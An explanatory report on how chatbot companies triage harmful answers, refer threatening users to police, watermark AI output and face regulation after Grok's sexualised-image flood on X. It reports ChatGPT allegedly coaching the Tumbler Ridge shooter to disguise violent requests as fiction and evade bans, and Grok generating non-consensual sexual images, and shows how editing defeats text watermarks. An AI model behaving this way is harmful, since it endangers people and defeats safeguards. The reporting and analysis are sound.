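Ordinary users can give an answer a thumbs down or report it to the company. Researchers have some other options. In October 2025, OpenAI's listed safety measures included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, and a network of outside red-teamers.

Much less is known about how quickly companies respond. The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* count reports and government requests rather than measuring waiting times. The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to publish how long they typically take to act on notices of illegal content, and OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* covers ChatGPT Search. But wrong medical advice is usually legal, so complaints about it may not count as such notices.

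The best-known quick response is OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but that failure was very public. A user who reports a single bad answer can't expect the company to act as fast.

### How a report becomes a fix

Suppose the man with back pain learns the correct dose and presses thumbs down. His rating joins many others that have nothing to do with safety. If the company gets 100,000 such ratings a day and a reviewer can read 200 conversations, reading them all would take 500 reviewers. Software can instead score the conversations for likely harm and send the top 2% to ten reviewers. But a calm, well-written answer with one wrong number can get a low score, so a written report that the dose is dangerous is far more useful than a thumbs-down.

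The reviewer checks the dose against a reliable source and works out what failed. The chatbot may have broken a clear rule, or the company's policy may not cover the case, just as *AILuminate*'s rules don't cover whether medical advice is true. The reviewer needs the whole conversation because the man may have asked about a different drug or given the wrong weight for a child.

Staff then write new examples, because training on one corrected answer may teach the chatbot little beyond that exact question. They would vary the drug, the wording and the patient, and include questions where a high dose is correct so that the chatbot doesn't learn to refuse all questions about doses. Meta used much the same method to stop its character chatbots from replying to Hindi speakers in English.

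How the company uses examples of harmful answers depends on what went wrong. It can train a filter to recognise a new way of disguising a request about explosives, but a small filter probably can't check the dose of every medicine. For false medical advice, the company would do better to retrain the chatbot or have it look up answers in a medical reference.

Finally, the company adds the failed prompts to a regression test, a set of prompts it runs before every release to check that old faults have not returned. It has to run each prompt many times because a chatbot's answers vary. If a new version still gives the wrong dose 5% of the time, a single run will probably miss the fault, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance of catching it.

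Running a test like this on the sunscreen prompts would have alerted Microsoft to Copilot's change between September and December 2023, but it would not have caught new phrasings that nobody had reported.

Privacy protections limit every stage of this work. Many chatbots let users keep their conversations out of training, and some offer temporary chats that are not saved to the history. If a user deletes a conversation before anyone reads it, the company may be left with a thumbs-down and no answer to examine. Reviewers can sometimes write an artificial conversation that reproduces the fault, but only if they know what the fault was. Access rules also slow reviewers down. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality because the conversations may include medical histories and confessions.

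Keeping all conversations for longer would make faults easier to trace, but it would also expose more private material to staff, courts and hackers. A reasonable compromise is to ask users who report an answer whether the company may keep that conversation until it has fixed the problem.

### Telling the police

The measures described so far act on text, software or accounts. Reporting someone to the police can stop them from carrying out a plan, even if they have memorised the chatbot's answer.

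OpenAI's policy is to tell the police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A threat can meet this test even if the user doesn't name a target, a weapon and a time. The most serious cases get a further investigation, which uses structured criteria and advice from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI handles self-harm differently. ChatGPT's training is meant to make it acknowledge the user's feelings and steer them towards help, Gizmodo reports.

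Some referrals seem to have interrupted real danger. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded the places she visited and described waiting for her in a car park. He also told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, though his lawyer said he owned none. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

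A case in Brazil is more disputed. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was answering its questions.

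Anthropic also reports users. It says it may share information in limited emergencies to prevent death or serious injury. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a case in which a filter flagged a woman's entry and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat. She faces a charge under a Florida law on written threats that applies only if another person may view the message, so her case could test whether the law covers a chat with a machine. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals within six weeks and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either.

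#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at a secondary school, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). About 25 others were injured, and the attacker died at the school.

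OpenAI had closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account the June before the shooting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that the company's misuse systems detected the account and that OpenAI banned it without telling the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that she had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

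O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" when they banned the account. She said the company had loosened its referral criteria several months before the letter and would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the attacker had got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

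A later Mother Jones investigation said ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to present violent requests as fiction and had given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources, which makes these details hard to check.

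Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in September. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health services and to release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

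It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. It would have come eight months earlier, and the police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. But a report of violent fantasies might have changed how they judged those visits.

#### Should companies report more users?

OpenAI already reports many more people than it used to. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, The Wall Street Journal found that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and that some staff wanted to refer more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. In the third quarter of 2026 it made over 200 referrals, a pace of about 800 a year, or 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo notes that it hasn't disclosed how many led to arrests or charges.

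The main argument for reporting more users is that a chatbot company may be the only one that knows about a user's plan. Tumbler Ridge also shows that banning a user does not always remove the danger. A threshold of imminent harm excludes people who are still gathering information. They probably include many of the hundreds of ChatGPT users who, according to the Journal, asked about poisons and biological weapons.

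The main argument against reporting users to the police is that most people who write about violence never commit any. If a company reported 10,000 users a year and one in 100 was planning an attack, the police would learn of 100 plans but also investigate 9,900 people who had none. A wrongly blocked answer wastes a few minutes of a novelist's time, but armed officers at the door could terrify a family or endanger someone in a mental health crisis. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave such distress, along with privacy, as its reason for avoiding over-enforcement.

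Wider reporting could also discourage some people from confiding in a chatbot that might have told them where to get help. Others might move to downloadable models that no company monitors, though nobody knows how many people would respond in either way.

Some people want the law to decide when companies must report threats. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* names unclear legal rules and false alerts as the main obstacles to compulsory reporting. US law already requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. But reviewers can usually recognise an abusive image from the image itself, whereas a message that looks like a threat may be a real plan, fiction or a passing outburst. A law that punished companies only for missed threats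 would push them to report almost every message that might be one.

A narrower rule seems easier to defend. Whenever staff ban somebody for violence, a second team should decide whether to tell the police, and should review the case again if the person returns. This would have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker without exposing everyone who writes angrily about a former partner, though it still depends on good judgement. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, an OpenAI policy head, told a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport that experts on the legal team make these decisions.

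For less urgent cases, companies can alert someone closer to the user. Since July 2026 OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence, and it plans to tell them when it pauses one too. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. A relative may respond more gently than a police officer, but may also be the person the user fears.

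OpenAI has promised to publish a report on its violence safeguards every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to including any particular figures, such as the share of referrals that police found groundless. Without figures like that, outsiders can't judge whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few.

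## Limiting the spread of harmful output outside the chat

Answers that a user has already copied out of the chat can still spread after the chatbot company bans the user or calls the police. Other people may be reading them on services the company doesn't run, often without knowing that a chatbot produced them. Limiting the damage at this stage requires someone to recognise the copy and its host to be willing or obliged to act.

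### How answers leave the chat

Most answers that leave the chat are probably copied and pasted. Pasted text carries no sign of its origin unless the company has built a pattern into the chatbot's choice of words. A saved image may contain a record of how it was made, but a screenshot of that image won't.

AI tools can produce misleading material very quickly. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Menz and colleagues in which a language model wrote 102 misleading articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. Other tools made 20 realistic pictures in under two minutes. Readers may not notice that such text is false or that a machine wrote it. In another experiment, 697 people rated false tweets written by GPT-3 as true more often than false tweets written by humans, and they struggled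 to tell which tweets GPT-3 had written.

However, people have to see, believe and act on a false article before it hurts anyone. Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence connecting AI-generated health falsehoods to lasting changes in behaviour or to injured patients. That is a gap in the research, so it doesn't show that the articles are harmless.

Chatbot companies also publish some conversations through share links. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link could tick a box that let search engines list the page. Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations through Google. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages, but by then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of them, according to 404 Media. That August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button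 gave no warning about search engines. Some contained instructions for making drugs and bombs, so anyone using a search engine could find answers that Grok's safeguards had failed to block.

A person can also spread falsehoods by building a chatbot for others to use. When researchers instructed five language models to mislead people about health, 88 of 100 answers contained disinformation. The victims of such a chatbot would be the people asking it questions, and nothing in their prompts would look suspicious.

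A chatbot's false answers can spread through other software. In 2023 Google's search results showed the false claim that eggs can be melted, which Google had taken from a chatbot's answer on the question site Quora. Chatbots that search the web can also repeat such claims, so a reader who checks one chatbot against another may mistake a repeated error for confirmation. Once a developer has trained a new model on the false page, deleting the page does not undo any effect the claim had on the model's weights.

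### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that readers can't see but software can measure. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens, then makes the marked ones slightly more likely. A detector with the same key can recreate the division at every position and count the marked tokens.

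Text written by a person should contain marked tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of marked ones, and p is the share that would be marked by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of marked tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is marked and a 200-token answer contains 130 marked tokens, the surplus is 30, the typical fluctuation is about 7.1, and z is about 4.2. With a cut-off of 4, the detector would attribute this answer to the chatbot. It would also wrongly attribute about 30 of every million human-written texts to the chatbot.

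Now suppose somebody replaces half of the tokens. About 65 of the 100 remaining tokens are marked, along with about 50 of the 100 new ones. The total falls to 115 and z to about 2.1, so the detector misses the text. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would catch it but would also wrongly flag about 23,000 of every million human-written texts. The real drop may be larger, because changing one token also changes which tokens count as marked in the next position.

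Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of tokens are marked, z is 0.3 × √T, so an unedited answer needs about 178 tokens to reach a z of 4. A social media post of 50 tokens reaches only 2.1. If half of its tokens are replaced, an answer needs about 712 tokens. A watermark is therefore more useful against long fake articles than against short posts, insults or scam messages.

Google uses a different method in SynthID, its watermarking system. The model draws several candidate tokens according to their usual probabilities, and a secret key assigns scores to each one. The candidates compete on these scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the winner goes into the answer. The detector looks for text whose tokens have unusually high scores. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) tested the system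 on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked answers.

Google acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens its text watermark, and that watermarking works less well on factual answers. When only one word is correct, the software can't substitute another. A wrong dose in a one-line answer would be almost impossible to trace this way.

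A missing watermark shows very little, since the text may come from a person, another company's chatbot or a downloaded model whose user has switched the watermark off. Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a particular chatbot wrote much of the text, but it doesn't identify the user or show whether the text is true.

### Marks and matching for images

Images leave more room for a watermark than text does, because a picture has millions of pixels and small changes to them are invisible. SynthID marks both, and Google designed the image watermark to withstand common changes such as cropping and compression.

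Signed provenance metadata is a record of a file's origin, attached to the file. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. When a generator creates an image, its software calculates a hash (a short code that depends on every part of the data), adds details such as the name of the tool, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. A viewer's software can check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has altered the image without signing a new record, the two hashes won't match.

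Image matching finds copies of pictures that people have already identified as abusive. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children share lists of hashes of these pictures with online services, which can then check every upload against the lists without holding copies of the pictures. Systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use hashes that change only slightly when the picture does, so they can recognise a smaller or recompressed copy.

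| Method | What it recognises | After light editing | After a screenshot and re-upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image watermark | Images from tools that add that mark | Usually still detectable | Often still detectable, but weaker |
| Signed metadata | Files with a signed record | No longer matches, unless the editing software signs a new record | Lost |
| Matching | Images already on a list | Usually still matches | Usually still matches |

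The methods complement each other fairly well, but none detects a new abusive image from a generator that adds no marks. Matching is especially weak against image generators because a user can request another version of the same fake nude, and the new picture may differ too much from the listed one to match. To catch such pictures, a service needs a classifier that examines the content, which will raise some false alarms and miss some abusive images.

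### Grok's images on X

The largest known case of a chatbot spreading harmful images took place on the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In the winter of 2025–26, users could ask Grok there to alter photos of real people, and it posted the results publicly, so the images spread with almost no copying. Grok's developer, then called xAI, also owned X and therefore controlled both the image generator and the network.

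Users got the editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

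The two main estimates of how many images were sexualised come from the Times and the nonprofit CCDH. The Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images, and checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the nine days' posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about three million in total.

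CCDH's figure is higher partly because it covers men and children and two more days. Its definition also included people in swimwear, whether or not they had agreed to the picture, so neither total is a count of images made without consent. The estimate for children is less precise because CCDH found only 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. From these it estimated about 23,000 overall, but chance could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

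These figures count posts and don't show how many people saw them, but the scale was still new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

#### What X restricted

Conger and colleagues report that X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January (other accounts say 9 January), and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people in images. Grok's account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, much as a filter that blocked a single word would. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app or website, where a week later users could still make sexual images in private and then post them to a social network in one more step.

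X was slow to remove the existing images. AI Forensics, a European research group, found that most of the content it examined was still on X in early January, although Grok's account had publicly acknowledged the abuse. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. They included a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok had altered to show her in a bikini. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it.

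X could have found these images without watermarks or user reports because Grok's own account had posted them, whereas other networks have to work out which uploads came from a generator. X could have hidden all the images and restored the harmless ones after a check. By CCDH's estimate, this would have temporarily hidden about 1.6 million images that weren't sexualised, which seems a minor drawback.

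#### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. Most other authorities began investigations. Blocking a chatbot can take effect quickly, but it also stops harmless use throughout the country.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October and Ofcom had made no findings. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, partly because X had fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

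Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that under British law, an AI-generated image that a user shares on a social network counts as user content and falls under the same rules as a human-made one. But Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom can't currently investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images.

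The EU's case is about whether X assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok to the network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to examine such risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that platforms shouldn't be able to leave a built-in chatbot out of these reports. Her argument is convincing because the chatbot was creating the content that the network then had to control. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision.

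Canada reached a conclusion faster. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its findings under the country's private-sector privacy law in June 2026, five months after opening its investigation, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The companies had argued that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The commissioner rejected this and held that the companies would have needed express consent from the people in the pictures, according to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?*. But as Mullick (2026) points out in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*, the commissioner can't fine companies or order them to change. The office used the case to ask for both powers.

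### Marking and removal laws

For content outside the chat, governments have adopted marking rules, which help people and software recognise that AI produced it, and removal rules, which require services to take certain material down.

#### Marking in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video it produces. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. They must do the same for AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. Chatbot providers must ensure that users are told they are dealing with AI.

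These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that generators on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

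A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. It generally calls for several layers of marking, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act*. This is sensible, because a watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. But the law leaves some large gaps. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, companies don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends it where feasible. The duty to label deepfakes also doesn't apply to people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, which probably describes most of those who asked Grok to undress someone.

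#### Labelling in China

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and put more of the work on platforms. Companies that generate content must add hidden labels in the file's metadata and, in many cases, visible labels too. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but they detect other signs of AI generation, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content.

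The rules also forbid people from removing or forging labels. Grading the labels by certainty is a good idea, because a detector's guess is much weaker evidence than a signed record. But a picture from a foreign or privately run generator may have no hidden label, no declaration and no obvious traces.

#### Removal in the United States

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to let people report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform requirements.

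The deadline came four months too late for the people in Grok's pictures. Two days is also a long time on a social network. At its average rate in early January, Grok posted almost a million images in that time. The two days start only when somebody reports the image, and *From emergence to amplification* (Sheppard, Durnell and Haufler, 2026) notes that misinformation often goes undetected for 10 to 20 hours after publication. If a victim needed 20 hours to discover a fake nude, it could stay up for almost three days without the platform missing its deadline. Because the law requires platforms to look only for identical copies, a victim may have to report each new version separately.

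The law does help victims, because they don't have to prove that AI made the picture or find out which company's generator produced it. The request depends on the content of the image and the lack of consent, so it works even after someone has removed every mark from the file.

#### Banning the generators

The EU now also tries to stop some harmful images from being made, and on 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* traces the ban to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also postponed other parts of the AI Act. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than twice the limit for missing marks. Henna Virkkunen,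 the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it is "not nearly enough" to take images down later or disclose that AI made them.

On the same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding such tools. A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, particularly when the guidelines explaining it are still a draft. But small websites can move abroad or change their names, so pressure on app stores and search engines may do more than fines. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had finished enforcing the existing one against X.

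### What labels achieve

A mark in a file helps readers only if the platform keeps it and shows them a label. In 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested this by posting AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of its 516 posts. Some failed to recognise content from their own company's generators. The same year, The Washington Post uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight social apps. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

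Both tests took place before the EU's marking duty began, so platforms may do better now. Low coverage matters because people may assume an unlabelled picture is real. If a platform labels 300 of its 1,000 AI-generated pictures, a user who has learned to look for the label could find the other 700 more convincing than before.

Labels have fairly small effects on readers. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people think it less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether or not AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

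Labels may do even less against persuasive arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an AI expert had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved people's opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, although nearly everyone believed them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice also swayed people whether or not they thought an AI had written it.

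These results are less surprising given that a label shows where content came from, and harmless AI content has the same origin as harmful AI content. Baydili and colleagues give the example of a simulated patient used in teaching, which is artificial but not misleading. Labeling a correct summary of vaccine research could therefore do some harm by making people doubt it. A person can also copy out a chatbot's false medical advice and post it as their own without needing a label.

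Labelling a sexual image as AI-generated does little to reduce the harm to the person it depicts. Everyone who saw the pictures on X could see that Grok's account had posted them, which is about as clear a label as a platform could provide. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, demanding that it be deleted immediately because she had never given permission.
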